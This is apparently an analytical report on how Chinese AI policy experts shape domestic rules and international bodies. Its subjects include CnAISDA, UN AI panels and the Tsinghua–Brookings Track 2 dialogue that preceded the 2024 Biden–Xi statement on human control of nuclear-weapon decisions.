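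Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September 2024 Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations about a research network that would do roughly the same job. A network was politically easier because the government could include the main contenders without choosing among them. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organizations.

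The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its public debut in February 2025 at an event that I-AIIG and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted alongside the AI summit in Paris. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who leads work on AI and security at CISS, introduced CnAISDA as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes and wrote that it had government support. It remains unclear which part of the government supports it. Singer and colleagues suggest the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning body, as one possibility.

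Tsinghua is at the center of CnAISDA. The association's listed address and telephone number are at the university. Singer and colleagues profile four people as its builders: Xue, Fu and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who are at Tsinghua, and Zeng, who is at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Peking University has a much less visible role. The other participants include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the industry ministry.

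The document presented in Paris proposed a framework centered on the United Nations, with safety institutes sharing methods and discussing common risks. The English text also included "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text included early warnings about such systems but no thresholds, so it commits its supporters to less. The name also differs, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

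In June 2025, four months after its launch, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in meetings with foreign counterparts, and its website was only in English. Singer and colleagues saw few signs that it would test models, although some of its members already tested them.

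CnAISDA's later influence inside China is hard to detect. Singer and colleagues had named the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test, but the government's action plan and the company safety pledges of that month can be explained without CnAISDA. The AI Industry Alliance had already collected similar pledges from 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. WAICO has since given the Chinese government its own forum for talks with other governments, which may reduce the need for an association whose official standing is uncertain.

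### Do experts change decisions or justify them?

The most detailed account of how China makes its AI rules comes from Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, who describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, an event or a new technology creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology then shape how officials see it. Scholars, journalists, companies and think tanks argue over solutions, and finally the ministries negotiate a text. Ideas can move back and forth between the layers. Xi sets the direction and can block a policy, but Sheehan finds no sign that Xi managed the details of the early AI rules. Academics have more say than technology executives in the debates over solutions, the reverse of the usual pattern in the United States.

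The opposing view is that leaders decide first and experts then supply reasons. The education ministry's 2014 plan for university think tanks gives this view some support, because it listed guiding public opinion among their jobs. The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" also fits, because the expert committee adopted it from Xi.

The history of the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms contains evidence for both. The regulation began with the Party's alarm over Toutiao, a news app whose algorithm chose stories for each reader. In December 2016 the app's founder said that it did not need an editor-in-chief, and *People's Daily* soon published a rebuttal. By April 2018 regulators had ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. This happened before the CAC asked the technical committee to study the subject, so experts did not persuade the Party that these algorithms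 were a problem.

One article of the regulation has a different origin. It requires platforms to protect workers whose schedules and pay depend on algorithms, which is unrelated to the CAC's usual concern with content. Sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had spent years studying food couriers. In September 2020, a magazine drew on their research for a long report on riders who broke traffic laws to meet impossible delivery times, which caused public outrage. Advisers who worked on the regulation told Sheehan that this report was the reason for the article on workers. The scholars helped put the problem on the agenda, but the CAC was also following the State Council, which had issued its own policy on platform workers in July 2021, a month before the CAC published its draft.

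Sheehan's method favors ideas that succeeded, because he starts from finished regulations and traces their contents backward. A study that started from scholars' proposals would find many more failures, including the draft AI laws. The advisers he interviewed also have an interest in seeming influential. His forecast for the AI law was wrong, which shows that lively debate among experts is not a reliable sign that the leadership will act.

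The draft laws also count against the opposing view that scholars only justify decisions, because scholars kept designing agencies and permit systems that the government had never agreed to. Most plausibly, experts have real influence over wording and secondary provisions once the leadership has chosen a problem, but much less over the choice itself. The committee's norms fit this pattern, since officials adopted the general headings but left out the right to terminate.

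The committee's phrase about human control came two years before Xi's, but the dates alone don't show that the wording came from scholars. The committee worked for a ministry, and officials may have approved or even suggested the phrase. The committee's successive internal drafts would show who introduced it. A dated internal reference, together with the leader's instruction and the ministry's plans from before and after, would be even stronger evidence.

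Another useful test is whether an agency changes a position it has already put in writing. The CAC did so when it softened its 2023 draft rules on generative AI, but companies had made some of the same complaints as scholars, and the leadership wanted faster growth after the pandemic. Crediting the scholars would require a change that they asked for, that companies opposed or ignored, and that the CAC had at first resisted. A good example would be a future AI law that restored a right to terminate AI systems over developers' objections.

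## Chinese academics on UN and other international AI bodies

Some scholars who advise the Chinese government on AI also sit on international bodies. Their work on these bodies leaves a better public record than internal references do, because the organizers publish membership lists and finished texts. But the texts are collective and seldom show who argued for what.

| Body | Chinese members | Who chose them | Capacity |
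|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023–2024 | Zeng Yi, Zhang Linghan | UN Secretary-General | Personal |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026–2029 | Song Haitao, Wang Jian | UN General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Personal |
| International AI Safety Report, expert panel, 2025 edition | Zeng Yi | Chinese government | Government nominee |
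| International AI Safety Report, senior advisers, 2026 edition | Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | The report's organizers | Individual researchers |
| Internet Governance Forum, Leadership Panel, from 2022 | Xue Lan | UN Secretary-General | At-large member |

### The UN advisory body

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI to propose ways for states to govern the technology together. After a call for nominations, he chose 39 members, including two who worked in China, Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan. Both also worked on AI rules at home, Zeng on the science ministry's expert committee and Zhang on one of the draft AI laws written by scholars.

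In its final report, published in September 2024, the advisory body proposed an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue among governments. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), member states accepted both ideas that month in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly created the two bodies in August 2025.

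Few expert proposals on AI become official decisions as directly as this one, which two Chinese scholars, Zeng and Zhang, helped make. But all 39 members endorsed the report, and scientists and politicians had been suggesting an AI version of the UN's climate panel for years. No public evidence shows that Zeng or Zhang originated either idea.

### The Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the new panel, which does not cover military AI. The panel's 40 members serve for three years "in their personal capacity", and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their judgment, but the resolution does not require the UN to publish these disclosures.

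More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the panel. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that three UN bodies reviewed them before he sent his list to the General Assembly. The Assembly would normally have approved such a list without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026, 117 states voted in favor, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN account of the meeting. China's delegate asked the panel to make a "core issue" of capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to develop AI.

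Neither of the Chinese members comes from a policy institute. Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research laboratory backed by the provincial government. In 2024 he became chief expert of a new Chinese committee on AI. Jiang and Cao (2024) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that, according to the internet regulator, the committee would help promote China's views on how to govern AI.

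Song Haitao heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. The city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded it in 2019 in response to Xi Jinping's "strategic vision" for AI, according to UNIDO's *Yijing Wang*, a profile of one of its managers. Six months before his appointment, Song spoke publicly about helping poorer countries share in AI's benefits. Zhang (2025), *Shanghai AI Institute Chief Song Haitao Sets Out China's Plan*, presented his views as a national program, though the news service wrote the headline. Song's biography on the UN's *Panel Members* page praises his work in "high-level policy-making" but doesn't name his employer. Wang's biography doesn't mention the Chinese expert committee.

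The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, found that AI's abilities are improving faster than people can measure or govern them, and that a few companies and countries control most of the computing power. It also treated the gap between rich and poor countries as a matter of who can shape AI, as well as who can use it. That emphasis pleased Chinese commentators. China had asked for something like it, but so had developing countries, in a joint statement at the February meeting.

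One passage raises a possible conflict of interest. According to Fudan's summary, the report calls Qwen and DeepSeek an important force in open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Alibaba makes Qwen. However, few specialists would dispute the statement, and the panel also has members from Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Without drafts or minutes, readers cannot tell what Wang or Song added to the report.

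Fudan's summary lists the panel's donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation. None of the money came from China, and the summary warns that the donors' support should not simply bring their agenda with it.

### The safety report and the internet forum

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and reviews the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. It is led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel. Each participating state nominates someone to the report's expert panel. China nominated Zeng Yi for the first full edition (January 2025). For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list China among the nominating countries but not the United States.

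However, a nominee has little power over the text. The expert panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers had full discretion over the content. Tsinghua professors Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang had a similar role as senior advisers, reviewing a late draft. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, was more directly involved as a member of the writing group. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for experts from rival countries to put their names to it.

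Xue Lan sits on the Leadership Panel of the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-backed annual meeting on internet policy. The panel gives strategic advice and promotes the forum's work. Some seats are for governments, but Guterres appointed Xue to an at-large seat in 2022. The forum's profile of him, *Mr. Lan Xue*, still lists his leadership of China's national expert committee, an adjunct post at Carnegie Mellon and a fellowship at the Brookings Institution.

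In 2023 the Leadership Panel published *The Internet We Want*, which called for an internet that is open, free-flowing and respectful of human rights. Those aims are hard to reconcile with Chinese censorship, so Xue's membership did not stop the panel from taking a position that Beijing would not apply at home. However, a joint paper with such general aims is weak evidence of his own opinion.

### What I-AIIG did around the Geneva Dialogue

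The policy dialogue that the advisory body had proposed first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. I-AIIG had no formal role in the negotiations, but it took part in the preparations and held events around the meeting.

At a UN consultation in March, Xue welcomed the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance as "UN-led" and "broadly representative" (I-AIIG, *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance*, 2026). He asked for rules that contain risks while leaving room for innovation, for help in building knowledge and capacity across countries, and for national systems that can work together. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues count more than 1,500 written submissions during six months of consultations in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Xue's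 statement asked for both capacity-building, which only governments ranked first, and safety, which most other groups ranked first.

On the opening day, I-AIIG and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, held an official side event on scientific cooperation. Nearly 200 people came. The speakers included Song Haitao; Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN panel; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist; Kenya's technology envoy; and Shen Jian, China's deputy ambassador in Geneva.

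I-AIIG (2026) reports that Xue proposed that scientists defend the openness of their community, governments spend more on joint research and exchanges, and both create "safe zones" for work that benefits everyone, such as AI safety. In a safe zone, researchers from rival countries could keep cooperating when political relations were bad. He also called for closer ties among national AI safety institutes. Song argued that scientists need more access to advanced AI systems and computing power, which companies mostly control.

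The safe zones are Xue's most distinctive proposal, but he left open the hard question of which research belongs inside them. Some safety research is also useful to attackers. A test of whether a model can break into computer networks, for example, may show how to do it. Governments would be reluctant to let scientists decide what to include. Xue also objected to excluding researchers because of their nationality, which is most obviously a criticism of restrictions on Chinese researchers abroad. But China's own limits on its scholars' travel and foreign contacts hinder the same cooperation.

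### Partnerships with UN agencies

I-AIIG has a more lasting tie to the UN through United Nations University (UNU), the UN's research and teaching arm. In April 2026 the two launched a hub on ethical AI development at Tsinghua. United Nations University (2026) describes plans for joint studies of AI risks, a book series, a dual master's degree and internships that would prepare students for jobs in international organizations. Liang Zheng of I-AIIG coordinates the hub with Jaimee Stuart of UNU's institute in Macau.

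The hub gives I-AIIG a second name under which to appear, but no say in UN decisions, because the UN University does not make policy for member states. The hub was listed as a partner of I-AIIG's event in Geneva and helped organize its forum in Shanghai on 18 July. Several UN agencies supported that forum, and the head of the UN Development Programme gave the keynote.

At the Shanghai forum, Xue presented a draft of the index that I-AIIG had proposed the year before. The draft covers 92 countries, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). The index is I-AIIG's own, though the sponsors might suggest that it is a UN product.

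The same network was active in New York in September, when the UN University's policy research center hosted a meeting called "Governing AI in the Real World" during the General Assembly's annual session. I-AIIG lists the meeting among its own forums. It was an affiliate session of a wider program on digital technology, outside the Assembly's formal business.

### Did any proposal enter an official text?

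The Dialogue produced a summary by its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a treaty or a negotiated declaration. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of agreement they saw: AI's promise for development if countries weigh its risks, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and cooperation on "inclusive and interoperable approaches".

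Three of Xue's themes from March are there: balancing risks with benefits, building capacity and making national rules compatible. But the General Assembly had already put capacity gaps and compatible rules on the Dialogue's agenda in August 2025, seven months before he spoke. The safe zones are not among the four areas. The closest match is a general call for more cooperation and knowledge sharing, which could have come from any of dozens of speakers.

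The next chance is the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities, so an idea included in those understandings will have more official weight than a line in this year's summary. The term "safe zones" would also be fairly easy to trace, because few others use it.

### Independent experts or national representatives?

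When members promise to serve in a personal capacity, their votes and comments do not bind a government, but the promise cannot remove the pressures that come with their jobs. A better test of independence is whether they ever depart from their government's position in public, and the UN's role in governing AI is a good first issue to examine.

Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, supported the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI. China's ambassador in Geneva used the same phrase at the UN Dialogue, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council in July 2023, before he joined the advisory body, that the UN must play a central role. Xue's statement in March was also favorable to the UN. His October essay was more critical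 and proposed WAICO as the remedy, but Ma had already said that WAICO and the Dialogue should strengthen each other.

Xue's colleague Xiao Qian also stays close to the official line. In *China's vision for global AI governance*, a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN, Xiao (2026) praises one Chinese government initiative after another. But Xiao's list of barriers to cooperation includes both export controls on chips and rules that force companies to store data inside a country. China has such storage rules itself, though Xiao doesn't mention this. Listing them as a barrier is a small departure from the official line that a foreign reader can easily miss.

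The record on military AI is less informative. The General Assembly excluded it from both the panel and the Dialogue, so Song and Wang have no reason to discuss it as panel members. I-AIIG's account of its Geneva event doesn't mention it, although Guterres called for controls on autonomous weapons the same day. Zeng did tell the Security Council that humans must keep control of all weapons that use AI. China's 2021 position paper on military AI also called for human control of weapons, but most governments could accept a principle that general.

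For comparison, the Scientific Panel's two American members joined even though their government opposed the panel's creation in its current form and voted against the whole list of members, including them. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies them as Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. Their membership shows that they could join without their government's support, but it doesn't prove that either wants the UN to lead on AI. It also doesn't show their views on a UN role in military AI, because the same mandate applies and neither specializes in weapons.

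China has supported each of the UN bodies its scholars joined, so their agreement with the government is weak evidence that they follow instructions. People who accept a seat at the UN tend to think the UN is useful, and many developing countries share China's view. But given the Party's control over universities, a Chinese professor probably could not join a body that Beijing had voted against.

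Some members from other countries also have government ties. Yutaka Matsuo, the Japanese member, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. The Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank and chairs a national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine objected to his appointment, citing a possible conflict of interest. Unlike Matsuo, Wang sits on a committee whose stated purpose includes promoting his country's views abroad.

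Song and Wang can still give independent technical advice, for example on how to test a model. On political questions, it is safer to assume that Chinese members will stay within their government's position unless they openly depart from it. Britain has asked the Scientific Panel to publish its procedures for handling disagreement among members. If those procedures allow signed dissents, outsiders could begin to see what individual members think.

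## The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue and human control of nuclear weapons

The new UN bodies on AI do not cover military uses, so Chinese and American experts have had to discuss those elsewhere, including in the Track 2 dialogue between CISS and the Brookings Institution. Participants in the dialogue agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a very similar statement. It is hard to establish whether the experts helped bring about the presidents' statement, but more of the evidence is public than for most claims of scholarly influence in China.

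### CISS and its people

Tsinghua founded CISS on 7 November 2018. CISS's *External Security Risks for China 2026* (2026) describes offering policy suggestions to decision-makers as one of the center's two objectives. The directory On Think Tanks lists another aim, improving foreign understanding of China's ideas and policies.

The founding chair, Fu Ying, was China's ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom and a vice minister of foreign affairs. According to the biography printed with Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, she also chaired the foreign affairs committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. She was therefore well known to foreign governments before she took up AI.

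Da Wei, the current director, specializes in American foreign policy. He spent two decades at CICIR, the state security ministry's think tank, and was also assistant president of the University of International Relations in Beijing, according to the Delphi Forum's *Da Wei*. The Bush China Foundation's *Da Wei* credits him with hundreds of policy papers for the Chinese government. His deputy, Xiao Qian, has taken part in the AI dialogue since it began and often presents it in public.

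### How the dialogue began

In a Brookings webinar, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), Xiao described how the dialogue began. CISS held a session on AI at a peace forum in Beijing in July 2019, and Brookings then approached Fu about regular talks. Fu led the Chinese side. The American side was led by John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who was then president of Brookings.

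Chris Meserole, who helped start the project at Brookings, told the webinar that talk of an AI arms race was common in both capitals at the time, while trust was low and communication limited. Each government might build up its forces because it misread what the other was doing. He also thought norms on nuclear weapons had first emerged between two rivals and then spread, and he hoped norms on AI would do the same.

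Two private donors paid for the talks: the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, which belongs to the Australian mining businessman Andrew Forrest. CISS's later notices mention only Minderoo. Forrest gave closing remarks at the 12th round, and in September 2025 his foundation invited members of both teams to present their work to American, British, Kenyan and Danish officials in New York, CISS (2025) reports.

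The teams have met in person in third countries since the opening round in Beijing, and online during the pandemic.

| Round | Date and place | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | October 2019, Beijing; February 2020, Munich; October 2020, online | Off-limits targets and data, human oversight, international norms |
| 6 | April 2022, online | Definitions of autonomous weapons, rules for their use, testing |
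| 9 | February 2024, Munich | Shared terms |
| 10 | June 2024, Bali | Shared terms, AI companies, the official talks, a crisis simulation |
| 11 | October 2024, Venice | Catastrophic risk, disinformation |
| 12 | February 2025, Munich | Grading of risks, AI in military command |
| 13 | November 2025, Dubai | Grading of risks, loss of control, AI and nuclear weapons |
| 14 | February 2026, Munich | Loss of control, misuse by non-state groups, nuclear and biological security |

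The agenda has moved from weapons toward the dangers of advanced AI in general. The meetings have grown from more than 20 people in October 2021 to more than 40 at the 14th round, according to CISS (2026). The teams met again in Geneva in June 2026, between rounds, and in New York that September.

### Who takes part

Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, now leads the American team. Ryan Hass of Brookings and R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have also worked in government. CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025) reports that a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force co-chaired one session of the 12th round and an executive of the AI company Anthropic chaired another.

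CISS's *Interim Report* (2024) on the dialogue names 17 people on the Chinese team. They include two retired senior colonels from the military's National Defense University, a specialist in military law, scholars from Peking University and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, and an analyst from CICIR. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Two years earlier, the Chinese project lead was Zhu Qichao of the military's National University of Defense Technology (CISS, 2022).

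Neither team is made up of ordinary academics. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, add that the two think tanks invite official observers and send summary reports to their governments. Both governments have therefore been able to learn what the experts said.

### How a session runs

Each round of the dialogue lasts a day or two. Before the early rounds, the two teams exchanged written memos, and Meserole thought the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail. If a military believes its rival doesn't understand these failures, it will expect the rival to rush and will be tempted to cut its own testing to keep up. The memos showed that experts on both sides knew the dangers, which weakened this reason to rush.

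The teams also work through scenarios. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at the Hoover Institution, began with short hypothetical cases and later ran games in which Chinese and American participants played on the same team. In her cases, the malfunctioning weapon could belong to either China or the United States, so participants could discuss an accident without defending their own side. The scenarios have covered autonomous weapons, AI systems in space and the deep ocean, and language models that advise commanders. Each team wrote some of them, and Schneider found that the teams chose scenarios that reflected what they feared most.

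Meserole gave some of the credit to the privacy of the talks and to dinners between the teams. They published nothing for the first year, and personal contacts made before the pandemic helped when the talks moved online.

### What the teams agreed, and what they could not

The first results came out in December 2020, when Fu and Allen (2020) reported in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* that both teams wanted AI weapons to comply with international law, especially the principles of distinction (attack only military targets) and proportionality (do not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain). The teams also agreed that such weapons need appropriate human oversight or control and that the talks should continue. None of these points concerned nuclear weapons.

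In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* repeated the points on law and oversight and added that humans must control, and be responsible for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Chinese accounts from the same month are more guarded. CISS's interim report covers the risks of AI, terminology, scenarios and governance, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Xiao and Zhu say only that both sides emphasized the role of humans in a crisis. The Chinese team may have privately accepted the point about nuclear weapons but not felt free to announce it before its government did. After November 2024, CISS referred to it openly.

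Fu wrote in 2020 that a total ban on AI weapons was unlikely and that militarization was "all but inevitable". The Chinese team proposed sorting weapons into five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that rules could specify the human role at each level. Four years later, the teams still disagreed on how to distinguish "autonomy" from "intelligence", a distinction such a scale would probably need. They have been comparing their governments' definitions in joint glossaries.

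The two sides also did not settle how to apply their shared principle on law. Participants in the sixth round recognized that the hard questions were how each country interprets compliance and who answers for a violation. Participants in the early talks had also asked whether some targets or kinds of training data should be off limits, but the published points of agreement do not list any. Work on confidence-building measures, such as incident notices, remained exploratory, which Xiao and Zhu blame on falling trust and military rivalry. Schneider also noted that the United States had published policies on military AI that the teams could discuss, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable Chinese ones.

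### Did the dialogue prepare the Biden–Xi statement?

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

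In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The principle was therefore new only for China when it agreed in late 2024, and its reasons for agreeing then need explaining.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 | The United States, Britain and France make their joint commitment |
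| July 2023 | Zeng Yi tells the UN Security Council that humans should make the final nuclear decision |
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to hold official talks on AI |
| April 2024 | Brookings publishes the two teams' agreement on nuclear weapons |
| May 2024 | A US State Department official urges China and Russia to match the 2022 commitment; official AI talks take place in Geneva |
| August 2024 | Sullivan and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, meet in Beijing |
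| October 2024 | The 11th round takes place in Venice |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi make their statement in Lima |

The order of events is consistent with the claim that the dialogue influenced the presidents, and the experts' wording is close to theirs. The experts' ideas could have reached the presidents through the observers and the summary reports. Brookings offered the dialogue's work as preparation for the official talks, and its *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* had already suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a topic in January 2024.

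The participants differ in how much credit they take. At the 2025 webinar, Kahl said only that the presidents had "endorsed this principle" after the experts agreed on it. Forrest seemed to attribute the progress to the teams' glossary, which came out three months before the Lima meeting. That connection is doubtful, because the six terms the teams discussed for the glossary in February 2024 concern weapons, autonomy and human-machine interaction, and none is specific to nuclear weapons.

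Official contacts are the most obvious rival explanation, since senior officials did not need a think tank to agree on one sentence. In the White House readout, the paragraph containing the nuclear sentence opens by crediting "a candid and constructive dialogue on AI" between the governments. The newsletter AI Safety in China also traces the statement to the Geneva talks. Those talks went badly. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, report that the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions. The meeting produced no joint statement, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), and Hass later called it "shambolic". But the governments kept talking. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) noted that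 China's press release after Sullivan met Wang in August indicated a second round on AI would follow.

The idea was also circulating outside the dialogue. Zeng, who is not on CISS's team list, put it to the Security Council in a speech published as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). In November 2023, Breaking Defense reported signs that China was already receptive to keeping AI out of nuclear command. There were also unofficial channels besides Brookings, including a Track 2 meeting on AI in Thailand in May 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2024). The topics CISS (2024) published for the Venice round, six weeks before Lima, do not include nuclear weapons.

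Finally, the promise required both sides to give up very little, since no leader has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that neither country's choice to keep humans in control depended on the other's, so the governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. By this account, which comes from the dialogue's American host, there was little for the experts to change.

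The dialogue probably made the statement somewhat easier to agree on without causing it. American officials could learn from the talks that a Chinese team with military and intelligence ties accepted the principle, which made it safer to request. Chinese officials could learn that the Americans were asking only for a commitment the United States had already made. Both governments could have learned this through diplomats instead. A memoir or released memo showing that officials used the teams' reports between May and November 2024 would considerably strengthen the case that the dialogue helped.

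### What the statement binds

The statement is a political declaration. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) sets the two side by side. The sentence on nuclear weapons does not define human control or provide a way to check that either country maintains it.

The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still help to detect a missile launch, assess an attack or recommend a response. If an AI warning system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a president with a few minutes to decide might order a counterattack. A human would have made the decision, as the statement requires, but based on the system's mistake.

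Sun Chenghao of CISS raises a related problem in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint paper by members of both teams. He writes that in many systems supposedly under human control, the person only gives formal approval and has little chance to intervene. He therefore wants states to be able to demonstrate that the control is genuine. In the same paper, Kahl proposes that both countries also promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, rules and equipment through which a state orders or withholds a nuclear strike. Unlike the Lima statement, that promise would restrict what each side does to the other.

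Verifying any such promise would be hard. Kahl notes that outsiders can't easily tell a drone or satellite that runs AI software from one that doesn't, and that letting inspectors look inside could expose military secrets.

### What has happened to it since

Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting. The experts discussed AI and nuclear weapons again at the 13th round in Dubai, "building on the consensus" from Lima, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025).

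The fullest Chinese plan for developing the statement is Sun's chapter in the CISS report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He proposes bringing in Britain, France and Russia, taking the statement to the UN and perhaps extending it to other strategic weapons. Britain and France made their own commitment in 2022, so only Russia's agreement would add much. Sun also proposes breaking nuclear operations into steps, identifying the risks of AI at each and agreeing on red lines. He considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and thinks some uses may be beneficial.

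The governments have moved more slowly. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start official talks on AI, but that September *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) still dated the last official round to May 2024. So for almost two years after Lima, the two countries had no official talks dedicated to AI in which to work out what human control means.

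### Messaging, or only words?

One criticism is that the dialogue gives China a respectable platform for official views, and CISS's own notices lend this some support. CISS (2026) reports that when its delegation visited Geneva in June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador briefed the members on the government's positions, and Xiao gave UN delegates a talk on military AI that drew on official documents. The summary of the center's September trip to New York, on the CISS events page, mentions "providing insights into China's policy principles and positions". Xu (2025), writing in the state newspaper *China Daily*, also presented the webinar as a discussion of using AI in a human-centered way. Such events can give China a reputation for restraint even if it does not limit what its military does.

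This criticism fits the public events better than the closed rounds, because team members who won't let CISS print their names are not there for publicity. The Chinese participants don't always agree with one another. At the webinar, Lu Chuanying said that the current technical path would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities in all areas. Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists strongly believe it will. The Americans are hearing real opinions on such technical questions, but they are more likely to hear the official position on Chinese policy. A patient explanation of that position is still useful to a government that must plan around it.

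Critics also complain that the talks produce only words. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass said he had heard this skepticism inside and outside government. Edelman answered that officials rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study, and that experts can test ideas that governments can still disown. He said the talks rest on mutual interest and do not need mutual trust. Hass added that progress is "very jagged" and that some meetings seem to achieve nothing. Xiao conceded at the webinar that political tension had limited what the teams could do.

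*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) warns that talks about advanced AI could also do harm by spreading knowledge of how to build dangerous systems or revealing what a country's systems can do. This risk was small when the teams were discussing the law of war, but it is larger now that they discuss biological threats and ways to keep advanced AI under control, with people from AI companies present.

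Meserole made the boldest claim for the talks, saying he believed the early memos had helped to counter people who wanted to deploy military AI before it was ready. The memos are private, so outsiders can't judge how persuasive they were. Sisson notes that both militaries are still adding AI to their weapons and command systems. Any extra care in testing would be hard to see from outside.

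## How Chinese and American experts define the same terms

Early in their talks, the teams from CISS and Brookings found that without shared definitions they could not discuss military AI precisely. Each team has since published its own glossary, so outsiders can compare the two entry by entry. Both sides accept principles such as human control of weapons, but the glossaries show how much the meaning of such a principle depends on who defines it.

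### Two glossaries instead of one

In August 2024, the Brookings and CISS teams published definitions under the same 26 headings, in the same order. Brookings (2024) calls its glossary a "living document". Brookings added nine terms on risk and escalation in March 2025 and "loss of control" in January 2026, and CISS released its own entries alongside these additions.

Xiao Qian of CISS had hoped for a joint glossary. At the January 2025 webinar, which Brookings recorded, Xiao pointed out that China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult talks. Xiao's colleague Dong Ting saw more value in the differences, many of which an agreed compromise would have hidden. Dong said that in discussing "meaningful human control", the working group was trying to find out how each country's technology, security culture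 and view of risk shaped its understanding of AI.

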